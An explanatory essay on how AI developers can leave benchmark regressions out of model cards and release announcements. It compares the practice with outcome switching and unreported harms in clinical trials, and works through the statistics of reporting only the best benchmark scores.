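# Selective reporting of benchmark regressions in AI model releases and fine-tune cards

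## What is a regression, and how can a release document hide one?

AI developers test each new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish some of the scores when they release the model. A model has a regression when it scores lower on a benchmark than a named earlier model, called its predecessor. This meaning is unrelated to the statistical method called regression. The developer chooses which scores to publish, so it can leave a regression out. Leaving it out because the score fell is selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish based on how they came out.

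### What a score is, and what moves it

GPQA Diamond, one of the most popular benchmarks, consists of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software-repair tasks in which the model edits a code base and automatic tests check whether the edit worked. A model's evaluation suite is the full set of benchmarks that its developer runs on it, with all their settings. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the benchmarks in 139 releases from 2025 and think it unlikely that announcements include the whole suite.

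Running a benchmark on a model requires a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings used for the test. The harness for GPQA Diamond is little more than a prompt template, while SWE-bench Verified needs an entire program, also known as a scaffold, that shows the model files, carries out its commands and controls when the run ends. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

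Researchers disagree about how typical such gaps are. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a related coding benchmark under one harness and 55.4% under another, although the six leading models under the first harness were only 4.9 points apart. But most such comparisons run each setup only once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs of the same setup. Changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same setup did. The exceptions were large, with one harness trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the choice of harness changed average scores by less than a point, while the models were 27 points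 apart. A change of harness therefore often has little effect but occasionally has a large one, and readers can't tell which from the published score alone.

Scores also vary when the model stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap between results from the same model, harness and tasks when only the computing capacity of the test machines differed. Small benchmarks add sampling error. If a model gets 80% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), about 2.8 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4. A five-point drop may therefore be noise. Comparing the two models question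 by question would reduce this uncertainty, but that requires more than their overall percentages.

Calling a fall in a benchmark score meaningful requires a threshold, preferably one set before the results come in. Medical statisticians set such a threshold in advance and call it the non-inferiority margin, the largest fall that still counts as no meaningful loss.

The choice of predecessor matters just as much. A name like "GPT-4" covers several snapshots, which are fixed versions with permanent identifiers, and their scores can differ considerably. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists scores on a set of competition mathematics problems of 72.0% for the finished model, 78.0% for the preview from two months earlier, and 27.5% for the previous generation, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The finished model is therefore a six-point regression from the preview but a 44.5-point gain over Gemini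 2.0 Flash. For a fine-tune, which is a model made by further training another developer's published model, the natural predecessor is that base model.

### Capability regressions and safety regressions

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, while a safety benchmark mostly measures what it will do when someone asks for something harmful. Safety results are often violation rates, so a regression appears as an increase.

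Safety scores can get worse as a side effect of reducing needless refusals. Suppose a model refuses every request that looks more dangerous than some threshold. If developers respond to complaints about needless refusals by training it to follow instructions more readily, the threshold rises, and the model refuses fewer harmless requests but also answers a few more harmful ones. Google gave roughly this explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose automated text-safety violations rose 8.7 points as its instruction-following score rose 33.5. The reverse can also happen. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports fewer violations and more unjustified refusals.

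A model can refuse few benign prompts and still rarely produce unsafe content. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models refused benign prompts and how often they produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Across models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones. The corresponding rates were 0.26% and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B, and 0.80% and 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Changing how readily a model refuses trades one error for the other, but a model that is better at telling benign requests from toxic ones can do well on both. A developer who attributes a safety regression to greater helpfulness should at least report both rates.

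The same model can also have two safety results. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model could help with if it never refused from what it does help with once its safeguards are on. They found that companies rarely evaluate both. A new model may refuse more reliably than its predecessor and still be more dangerous if someone gets around the refusals.

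### Where the results appear

A release document is anything a developer publishes about its own model at launch. The announcement is the blog post or press release that most people read. The model card describes the model's uses, limits and test results. A system card covers similar topics at greater length and focuses on safety. Some developers also publish a technical report.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the first of these documents, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It was a record of one to two pages to accompany every released model, and they likened it to a reporting standard in medicine. They worried about systems, such as face recognition, whose errors fell hardest on particular groups and came to light only once the systems were in use, so they asked for results broken down by group. They also asked which version of the model the card describes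 and how it differs from earlier ones, which comes close to asking for regressions but does not do so explicitly.

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype card for Instagram's feed ranking, on the grounds that a card for one model cannot explain a product built from many. The meaning of the term has since changed. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of a single model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reviewer who had also gone through the cards for the previous three releases admitted to skipping parts of this one.

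A fine-tune card is the model card for a fine-tuned model, written by whoever did the extra training. Many are published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, lists a guidebook and a tool that the site offers to help people write cards. This help does not change their incentives. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues for better cards but concedes that developers have reasons to show their systems in a good light and may disclose selectively.

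When results are spread over several documents, a reader who checks only one may wrongly conclude that something is missing. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined what developers of code-writing models disclose about how they sourced the models. None of the four cards in the OLMo family gave evidence on emissions, so someone reading only the cards would have seen no change between releases. The technical reports linked from those cards gave this evidence for the first two releases but not for the later two.

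### Seven ways for a regression to disappear

The examples here are invented. Heron 1 and Heron 2 are successive models from one developer.

1. The developer drops the benchmark. Heron 1 launched with 64% on a test of factual recall. Heron 2 gets 58%, and its launch table has no row for factual recall.
2. A new benchmark replaces the old one. On the coding test in Heron 1's launch table, Heron 2 falls from 71% to 66%. The new table has a different coding test, with 48% for Heron 2 and nothing for Heron 1.
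3. The harness or effort setting changes. Under the same settings Heron 1 gets 70% and Heron 2 gets 66%. The developer lets Heron 2 reason for ten times as long and prints 74% beside the old 70%.
4. The comparison changes. A rerun turns Heron 1's published 70% into 63%, and Heron 2's 67% now looks like a gain. Or the table leaves Heron 1 out and sets Heron 2 beside Heron 0, at 51%.
5. An average covers a fall in one category. Heron 2's score for handling talk of self-harm drops from 91% to 84%. Three other safety categories improve, and the published average creeps up from 94% to 94.5%.
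6. Someone edits the figure after launch. On the first day the card has Heron 2 refusing 89% of harmful requests, against 94% for Heron 1. A week later the 89% has become 95%, with no note of a change.
7. The result sits deep in a long document. The developer announces its "safest model yet". On page 212 of the system card is a table in which two safety scores fell.

Replacing a benchmark without saying so closely resembles what is called outcome switching in clinical trials. Several of the other moves have precedents in comparisons between rival AI companies. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) describes how OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a general-knowledge test, using a prompt that makes the model reason step by step, next to rivals' scores obtained without it. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old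 GPT-4 scores, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Google's PaLM beat an OpenAI model overall on the same general-knowledge test but was substantially worse at coding and mathematics. Chan doesn't think such exaggeration is always deliberate. Companies update their models with little notice, and it is hard to pick the right version to compare against.

Careful developers do some of these things too. If the harness has changed, rerunning the predecessor under the new one is the only fair comparison. The problem is dropping the old figure without explanation. Corrections after launch are also normal. Anthropic's system card opens with a dated list of edits that readers can check. One edit changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. The card's executive summary also reports regressions in responses to talk of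 suicide and self-harm, so readers who stop after four pages will still see them. Anthropic's launch post covers alignment in a few lines and refers readers to the card for the rest.

### Unmeasured, withheld or disclosed

A regression may go unnoticed because the developer never ran the test, ran it but withheld the result, or published the result where few people look. These are very different accusations. The last is a complaint about editing. Only withholding can be selective reporting in the strict sense, and only if the developer withheld the result because it was bad. A developer with a standing rule against publishing the details of its weapons tests withholds good and bad results alike, and Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify some of that.

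Outsiders often cannot tell a withheld result from one that never existed, and a dash in a results table can mean either. Chan noticed that OpenAI's post on GPT-4o included six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, but could only wonder whether GPT-4o had done worse on the rest. Averages are an exception because computing one requires the individual scores. If a developer publishes an overall safety score but no category scores anywhere, it has withheld them, whatever its motive. A developer that expects a lower score can also skip the test and truthfully say that it has no result to report, which leaves readers as uninformed as if it had withheld one.

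The developer can easily clear up the ambiguity by saying which tests it did not run. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash card, Google reports no separate tests for the most severe risks and explains that it is relying on results for a more capable sibling model. Readers can see the gap even if they disagree with the reasoning. Preregistration would go further by having the developer make a dated record of what it will measure and report before anyone knows the results.

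A developer may also have good reasons to drop a benchmark. It may be saturated, with all strong models scoring so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are uninformative. Saturation is a weak explanation for a drop of several points, though, because a drop that large suggests the test can still tell models apart. The questions or answers may also have leaked. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of trials, and they discarded those runs. If the leak is in the training data, a lower score might even mean that the developer has cleaned the data.

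A benchmark's questions or official answers may also be wrong. A July 2025 review of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, found published evidence contradicting the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. None of these defects depends on how the latest model scored, so a developer who retires benchmarks for their faults ought to retire some on which its model has just done well. But Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in the 2025 announcements came after the review. Developers evidently kept citing a benchmark with known errors, so faulty questions are a less convincing explanation when a developer drops a benchmark just as its model's score falls.

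## What did clinical trials teach about results that go unreported?

Medical researchers have measured selective reporting for decades. They can do this because most trials now have a dated public record of what the researchers planned to measure, which auditors can compare with the published paper. AI releases have no such record, so medicine offers the best evidence on what people do when they can choose which results to publish.

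### Registries, outcomes and CONSORT

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a control, such as a placebo. An outcome is anything they measure to compare the groups, such as pain after eight weeks. Before the trial starts, they should name a primary outcome, which they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. They usually name some secondary outcomes too.

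Trial researchers need to name their main outcomes in advance because every extra outcome is another chance of a lucky result. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a worthless treatment is tested on 12 independent outcomes, the probability that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, and the probability of at least one significant benefit is about 26%. Real outcomes tend to move together, which lowers these figures, but researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the data still have a fair chance of finding a benefit that doesn't exist.

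A trial registry is a public database in which researchers record their plan before they begin. ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN Registry opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring advance registration for publication in its members' journals. Researchers can edit their entries later, but the registry keeps the old versions. The full plan, called the protocol, is longer and often private.

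CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist for papers that report trials. It dates from 1996, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item version. Researchers must list the outcomes they specified in advance and report, with reasons, any important changes made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes. CONSORT therefore allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they say so.

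Hundreds of journals endorse the CONSORT checklist. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review covering 16,604 trials, which found that papers in endorsing journals reported 25 of the checklist's 27 items more completely. They accept that this doesn't prove endorsement was the cause, since careful journals may be more likely to endorse.

### How an audit works

The most thorough test of whether journals enforce these rules is COMPare, a project based at Oxford. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, audited every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals. For each trial the auditors took these steps:

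1. They looked for a protocol dated before the trial started. If they found none, they used the registry entry as it stood before the start.
2. They listed every planned outcome, with its time of measurement and whether it was primary or secondary.
3. They read the paper and its appendices and coded each planned outcome as correctly reported, missing, or moved from primary to secondary or the reverse.
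4. They listed the outcomes in the paper that were not in the plan and checked whether the authors had said they were new.

The auditors counted any openly declared change as correct and did not judge motives. They also accepted different wording for the same outcome. A second researcher checked each trial and a senior colleague repeated the work, which took between one and seven hours per trial. They put their coding sheets online so that anyone could dispute them. They learned that two of the 756 discrepancies they had identified were mistakes. They disclosed in their paper that their own study had added two outcomes that were not in its protocol.

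### What COMPare found

The 67 trials had a total of 97 planned primary outcomes and 818 planned secondary outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes but only 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors did not identify as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they added. The auditors sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies that broke the CONSORT rules, and the journals published 23 of these letters.

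| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Undeclared new outcomes | Letters published / sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 32 | 5 / 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 25 | 2 / 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 53 | 0 / 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 192 | 16 / 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 63 | 0 / 20 |

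The smallest samples in this table mean little, since the *BMJ*'s included only four primary outcomes. The *New England Journal*'s results are more informative. Its papers reported primary outcomes almost perfectly but left out or misplaced more than half of the secondary ones, so close attention to the headline result evidently doesn't extend to the other results.

The number of new outcomes also depends on a counting rule. The auditors counted each measurement time as a separate outcome, because a researcher who measures at six times can pick the most flattering one. In one trial, which measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, this rule produced 21 unplanned outcomes. The trialists complained that it exaggerated the problem, which is a reasonable objection to the total of 365. The rule matters less for the primary outcomes, because most trials had only one or two.

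### How editors and researchers replied

The *New England Journal* said it had no room to report every secondary outcome, although its papers added an average of 2.9 undeclared new ones. It also said any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry, though this can take several hours. It denied ever having required authors to comply with CONSORT. *JAMA* said it would not ordinarily consider letters that merely pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes, and that mistakes in registry entries were mainly a matter for the registries.

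The editors of *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", since researchers sometimes discover that their original plan was poor. That is a good reason to allow changes, which CONSORT already does, but not a reason to leave them unreported. *The Lancet* published most of the letters, after an average delay of 150 days, and left the trialists to reply to them.

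Twenty teams of trialists responded to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed these responses and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. One team said its paper had promised to publish the missing cost results later, but the auditors could find no such promise. Another said registries often lack space for details of secondary outcomes, but registries set no limit. Others replied that trials are hard work, or that the discrepancies did not affect the main conclusion.

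One team argued that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. This defence is stronger than the auditors allow, because if nobody had seen the results, the results could not have influenced the choice of outcomes. But CONSORT still required the paper to declare the change. Different public records also listed conflicting outcomes for this trial, so readers could not have worked out which set was the real plan.

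These replies came from journals and researchers who had publicly accepted the rules, so even a widely supported rule may have little effect if nobody checks compliance. Checking may not be enough either, since *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies*, the 2023 review discussed next, mentions a trial that sent registry information to peer reviewers and found no effect on discrepancies.

### How common are discrepancies?

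COMPare covered six weeks of papers in five journals, but many other audits have used similar methods. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 of them. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a primary outcome that differed between registry and paper.

The result depended on which version of the registry entry the auditors used. Audits that used the current entry found a median of 26%, while the six that used the entry from before patients enrolled found 41%. Jones and colleagues infer that researchers often edit the registry afterwards to match the paper. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Changes to Prespecified Trial Outcomes*, by Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. They collected every past version of the entries for 1,747 trials at German university medical centres and found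 that in 592 of them (33.9%), researchers had changed an outcome in the registry after the trial began. To detect similar changes in AI model cards, an auditor would need copies saved on launch day.

The largest synthesis is *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which reviewed 89 articles, nearly all on medical research. It estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have at least one primary-outcome discrepancy, and between 50% and 75% have a secondary-outcome discrepancy.

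These ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average, so they don't show how much the individual audits differed. About 86% of the variation between audits of primary outcomes, and 90% for secondary outcomes, came from real differences in their methods or trials rather than from chance. A prediction interval, which estimates where the result of another such audit would fall, runs from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes and from 13% to 95% for secondary ones. The reviewers tested several explanations for the spread in primary outcomes, including the year of the audit and the kind of plan it used, but none clearly accounted for it.

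Some of these discrepancies may be innocent, because most of the audits did not report whether authors had disclosed their changes. Where auditors did check, only 4% to 19% of the studies with an outcome discrepancy disclosed it.

Selective reporting remains a problem in clinical trials. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of trials in patients recovering from knee replacement, found that only four of the 13 trials registered in advance reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registry entry. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) used registry histories to examine another 54 trials.

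The evidence doesn't show that commercial funding makes discrepancies more common. Of nine audits that compared funding sources, eight found no significant relationship with discrepancies and one found fewer in industry trials. The 2023 review also found discrepancies less often in industry-funded studies. Companies register trials more reliably too, with 7.8% of industry trials unregistered or registered late, compared with about a quarter of the others, according to *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*. Academics without a product to sell can still report selectively to advance their careers. Drug companies submit detailed results to regulators, which may make them more careful than their incentives alone would suggest, so their record offers little reassurance about companies that face less scrutiny.

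### Do the changes favour good news?

To show selective reporting, an auditor needs both a discrepancy between the plan and the report and evidence that the results influenced it.

The best evidence concerns how fully papers report their outcomes. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) identified only three studies that compared statistically significant outcomes with non-significant ones. In those studies, the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for significant outcomes. If papers fully reported half of the non-significant outcomes, for example, they would fully report 69% to 82% of the significant ones.

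Evidence on outcome switching is weaker because auditors often can't tell whether a switch favoured a significant result. They would need the result for the abandoned outcome, which the paper usually doesn't give. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 audit that found discrepancies in 46 trials. The auditors could judge the direction in only 23 of them, and 19 of those (83%) favoured a significant result. The share across all 46 could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the other 23 favoured significance, to 91%, if all of them did.

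Reviews of several audits give lower figures. Jones and colleagues report that a median of 50% of changes favoured significant results, which they think is an underestimate because auditors could not judge many cases. The 2023 review puts the share between 49% and 66%. It is hard to say what share to expect if researchers switched outcomes without regard to the results, so "about half" is not strong evidence either way. The 2023 review also found that studies with a discrepancy were no more likely than others to contain significant results. That could mean the switching was harmless, or that researchers switched mainly when a trial was failing and only sometimes got a significant result by doing so.

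Prieto and colleagues cite a 2024 study of stroke trials in which negative findings were associated with dropping or demoting outcomes, and positive findings with adding or promoting them. The equivalent in a model release would be dropping a benchmark on which the model did badly and adding one on which it did well.

Researchers can also keep the outcome and change how they analyse it, which is comparable to changing the evaluation harness in AI. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The estimated odds of bleeding with treatment ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 times the odds without it, so the choice of definition could make the effect look negligible or dramatic. Nobody showed that the original trialists had exploited this. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (Dwan, Altman and colleagues,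 2014) reviewed 22 studies of discrepancies in how trials were analysed, covering 3,140 trials. None of the studies investigated whether researchers had selected analyses because of their results.

### Do changed outcomes come with larger effects?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, examined 389 trials from a random sample of papers and found that 130 (33.4%) had changed a primary outcome. In 66 of these, the paper omitted the registered outcome or did not label it as primary, and in 40 it introduced a new primary outcome. The researchers then examined whether trials with changes reported larger benefits.

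The analysis covered the 338 trials with usable data and expressed each result as an odds ratio, where a value below 1 favoured the treatment. The combined odds ratio for trials that changed their primary outcome was 0.84 times the one for trials that didn't (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), which means that trials with changes reported effects about 16% larger.

This difference nearly disappeared when Chen and colleagues excluded trials with more than two groups. The ratio rose to 0.96, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.11. Trials with several groups were also more common among those that had changed an outcome. Extra groups may give researchers more comparisons to choose from, which would fit selective reporting, or these trials may differ in some other way. Because the study compared different trials, it can't show that changing the outcome caused the larger effect.

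### Harms are easier to lose

Most of this research is about whether papers exaggerate benefits. The closest parallel to a safety regression is an adverse event, meaning anything undesirable that happens to a patient during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Researchers usually design a trial to detect a benefit, and harms may turn up along the way. Safety regressions can also be side effects, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

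*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared journal articles with unpublished sources, such as company reports and registry records. In the studies that compared published and unpublished accounts of the same trial, a median of 46% of the published accounts contained information on adverse events, against 95% of the unpublished ones. In the eleven studies that compared the number of adverse events, a reader who relied on the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%.

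In 20 analyses that combined several trials, adding unpublished data on adverse events seldom changed the direction or statistical significance of the estimated risk, though it made the estimate more precise in 15. Three estimates of increased risk became significant and one lost significance. Golder and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because adverse events are often rare and 20 analyses are few. They also note that researchers may be more likely to publish comparisons of published and unpublished data when the gap is large, which would make the typical gap look larger than it is.

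Adverse events often go unreported in a paper because its authors apply a cut-off, such as reporting only events that affected at least 5% of patients. Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials*, studied these cut-offs in 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and seven of quetiapine for bipolar depression. They looked at events that patients mentioned spontaneously or in answer to an open question. For eight trials they had the clinical study report, a long document that the manufacturer writes for regulators. These reports appeared to list every event, which no public source did.

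The cut-offs had up to three parts: how common the event had to be, in which group of patients, and how much more common it had to be with the drug than with placebo. The researchers found five frequency thresholds, three choices of group and three rules about the difference, which make 45 possible combinations. They applied all of them to the full data. One quetiapine trial had recorded 316 different kinds of adverse event, and the number that qualified for reporting varied enormously:

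| Cut-off | Kinds of event reported, of 316 |
|---|---|
| At least 1% of patients in any group | 126 |
| At least 2% of patients in any group | 67 |
| At least 10% of quetiapine patients, and twice as common as with placebo | 5 |

Every public source on this trial that stated its cut-off used the last one. That rule excludes an event that affects 9% of patients on the drug and none on placebo, as well as one that affects 30% on the drug and 16% on placebo. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that any trial had fixed its cut-off in advance, so authors could have looked at the events first and then chosen a rule that hid the unfavorable ones, though there is no proof that they did. Even a rule chosen in good faith can leave out most of the harms, and readers who see only five events cannot tell what the other 311 were.

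A developer could likewise report only safety regressions above some size. That threshold would be a non-inferiority margin, so the developer should set it in advance and base it on the harm involved. A two-point rise in unjustified refusals is a nuisance, but the same rise in responses that assist suicide could be serious.

The 2025 version of the CONSORT guideline added an item on how researchers assessed harms, and an earlier extension discourages frequency cut-offs for reporting them. Advance registration may also be associated with better reporting. In the review of exercise trials, 62% of those registered in advance reported adverse events, compared with 46% of unregistered ones. But only 13 trials were registered in advance, and they were also larger and more often ran at several centres, so registration may explain little of the difference.

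### How far does the analogy go?

In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) drew an early comparison between clinical trials and studies that benchmark statistical methods. A dataset corresponds to a patient, a method to a treatment and an error rate to a clinical outcome. They thought that registration and protocols would transfer only partly. For a model release, it is more useful to treat each benchmark as an outcome and its tasks as the patients, because the question is which outcomes the developer reports.

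| Clinical trial | Model release | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and control | New model and predecessor | Well, but one company usually makes both |
| Patients | Tasks in a benchmark | Partly: both models can attempt every task, but the tasks are not a random sample of real use |
| Primary outcome | Headline benchmark | Poorly: the developer can choose it after seeing the scores |
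| Secondary outcomes | Rest of the evaluation suite | Partly: outsiders rarely know the full list |
| Registry entry | The predecessor's release document, for want of anything better | Poorly: it records what the developer reported last time, not what it planned this time |
| Outcome switching | Replacing a benchmark without saying so | Well |
| Adverse event | Safety regression | Well, though developers can test for many harms directly |
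| Clinical study report | Internal record of all test results | Partly: drug regulators receive the report, while internal test results may never leave the company |
| CONSORT | Proposed templates for model cards | Partly: the original template asks how versions differ, but not which tests the developer dropped |

The lack of a registry is the biggest obstacle to auditing model releases. COMPare could code an outcome as missing because a dated plan listed it. An auditor of a model release can only compare its launch table with the previous model's, which shows whether the developer kept reporting the same benchmarks, not whether it followed a plan. That comparison would also miss any new benchmark that the developer ran, failed and never mentioned.

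Outsiders can often find an unreported benchmark result themselves, whereas they can't repeat a large drug trial to learn what an unreported outcome showed. Anyone with access to two models and a public benchmark can run it on both, often cheaply, and see whether the score fell. This would settle many cases of the kind that defeat medical auditors, who know an outcome is missing but not whether it was unfavorable. It works less well if the benchmark is private, the developer has withdrawn the earlier model, or the result concerns a version without safeguards that only the developer can use.

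Developers can also take advantage of cheap reruns by reporting only their best score. If repeated runs of one model have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will average about 2.3 points above the model's true mean, which is enough to hide a two-point regression. A drug company can also run several trials and publicise the best, but each trial is slow and expensive and should be registered, while five benchmark runs may leave no public record.

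A subtler bias can arise without any intent to deceive. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that researchers may fix bugs more eagerly when a method they favour does badly. A developer whose new model drops five points will probably inspect the harness, fix any error and rerun the test. If the score had risen five points, the developer might not have noticed the same error. Each correction is legitimate, but published scores rise overall because errors that lower scores are more likely to be fixed. They suggest that whoever decides to look for a bug should not know which method produced the odd result. A developer could do this by hiding the models' names from the engineers who check the runs.

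Another difference is that an AI developer often controls both sides of the comparison. Many trials compare a new drug with a placebo or a rival's drug, while a new model is often compared with the company's own earlier one. The company therefore chooses the settings for both and can rerun the old model when it likes. It also has an incentive not to admit a regression, since that means telling existing customers that the upgrade is worse at something. The nearest medical counterpart is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an old one. Existing users usually want to know the same thing about the abilities they rely on.

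Auditors can apply the methods used in medicine to model releases if they have a dated list of what the developer meant to report, or can rerun the unreported tests. The medical rates are not a precise guide to how many releases hide a regression. A third of trials changed a primary outcome, but trials have far fewer outcomes than benchmark tables, and they have a formal plan and a convention about significance, which the tables generally lack. Even within medicine, another audit could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%.

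## How far can the choice of benchmarks mislead when every number is true?

Someone who tests a worthless drug on a dozen outcomes has a fair chance of finding one lucky result to publish. An AI developer with 20 benchmarks has an even greater advantage, because it can fill a whole table with lucky results and leave out the unlucky ones. Simple probability shows how much it can gain this way.

### Publishing the best 8 of 20

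Suppose Heron 2, the invented model from earlier, is no better than Heron 1 on average. The developer runs both on 20 benchmarks, and each change in score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer then publishes the eight largest changes.

1. Sort the 20 changes from best to worst. With a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 20 draws averages 1.87, the second 1.41, and so on down to 0.31 for the eighth.
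2. Multiply by 3 to get points. The top eight changes average 5.6, 4.2, 3.4, 2.8, 2.2, 1.8, 1.3 and 0.9.
3. Take the mean of those eight numbers, which is about 2.8 points.

The launch table therefore shows an average gain of 2.8 points for a model that hasn't improved. The 12 unpublished changes average −1.9.

The table will show no regressions if at least eight of the 20 scores rose. Each score is as likely to rise as to fall, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of rises and falls. Only 137,980 of them have seven or fewer rises, so the chance of a table without a regression is 87%.

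| Benchmarks published, of 20 | Average gain shown (points) | Chance that the table shows no fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 87% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 59% |
| 12 | 1.9 | 25% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0 | about one in a million |

Leaving out the four worst results is enough to create a one-point gain. Running more benchmarks and reporting only the best can also inflate the gain. The best 8 of 40 would show an average gain of about 4.1 points.

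The assumption of independence exaggerates the effect, since a model that gets worse at one coding test will probably get worse at others. If every pair of score changes has a correlation of 0.5, the expected average gain of the best eight drops to 2.0 points, and the chance that none of them is a fall drops to 62%. But most new models really are better than their predecessors, which makes regressions easier to hide. If Heron 2's true average gain is 2 points, and the changes are again independent with the same spread, about five of the 20 scores will still fall. The best eight will show an average gain of 4.8 points and will almost never include a fall.

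If the 3-point spread comes from real strengths and weaknesses in Heron 2, anyone who reruns the eight published benchmarks will find the same gains, and the table is accurate but unrepresentative. If the spread is only noise, the gains will disappear on a rerun. In real tables, the spread presumably comes from both. The next section covers which benchmarks developers publish.

### Why small regressions are hard to see

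Even with all 20 results, a reader would struggle to tell a real drop from bad luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 80% accuracy on 200 questions, about the size of GPQA Diamond, that is 2.8 points.

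The squared standard errors of two independent runs add up, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.0 points. By the usual 5% convention, the difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times that, or about 7.8 points. With 1,000 questions, the threshold is about 3.5 points.

These thresholds apply to the observed difference. A model whose true score has fallen by 3.5 points will cross a 3.5-point threshold only about half the time, because its observed fall is as likely to be too small as too large. A developer comparing independent runs would need more than 6,000 questions to catch a true two-point fall four times out of five, and many benchmarks have a few hundred. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it found no significant regression even when its tests had little chance of finding one.

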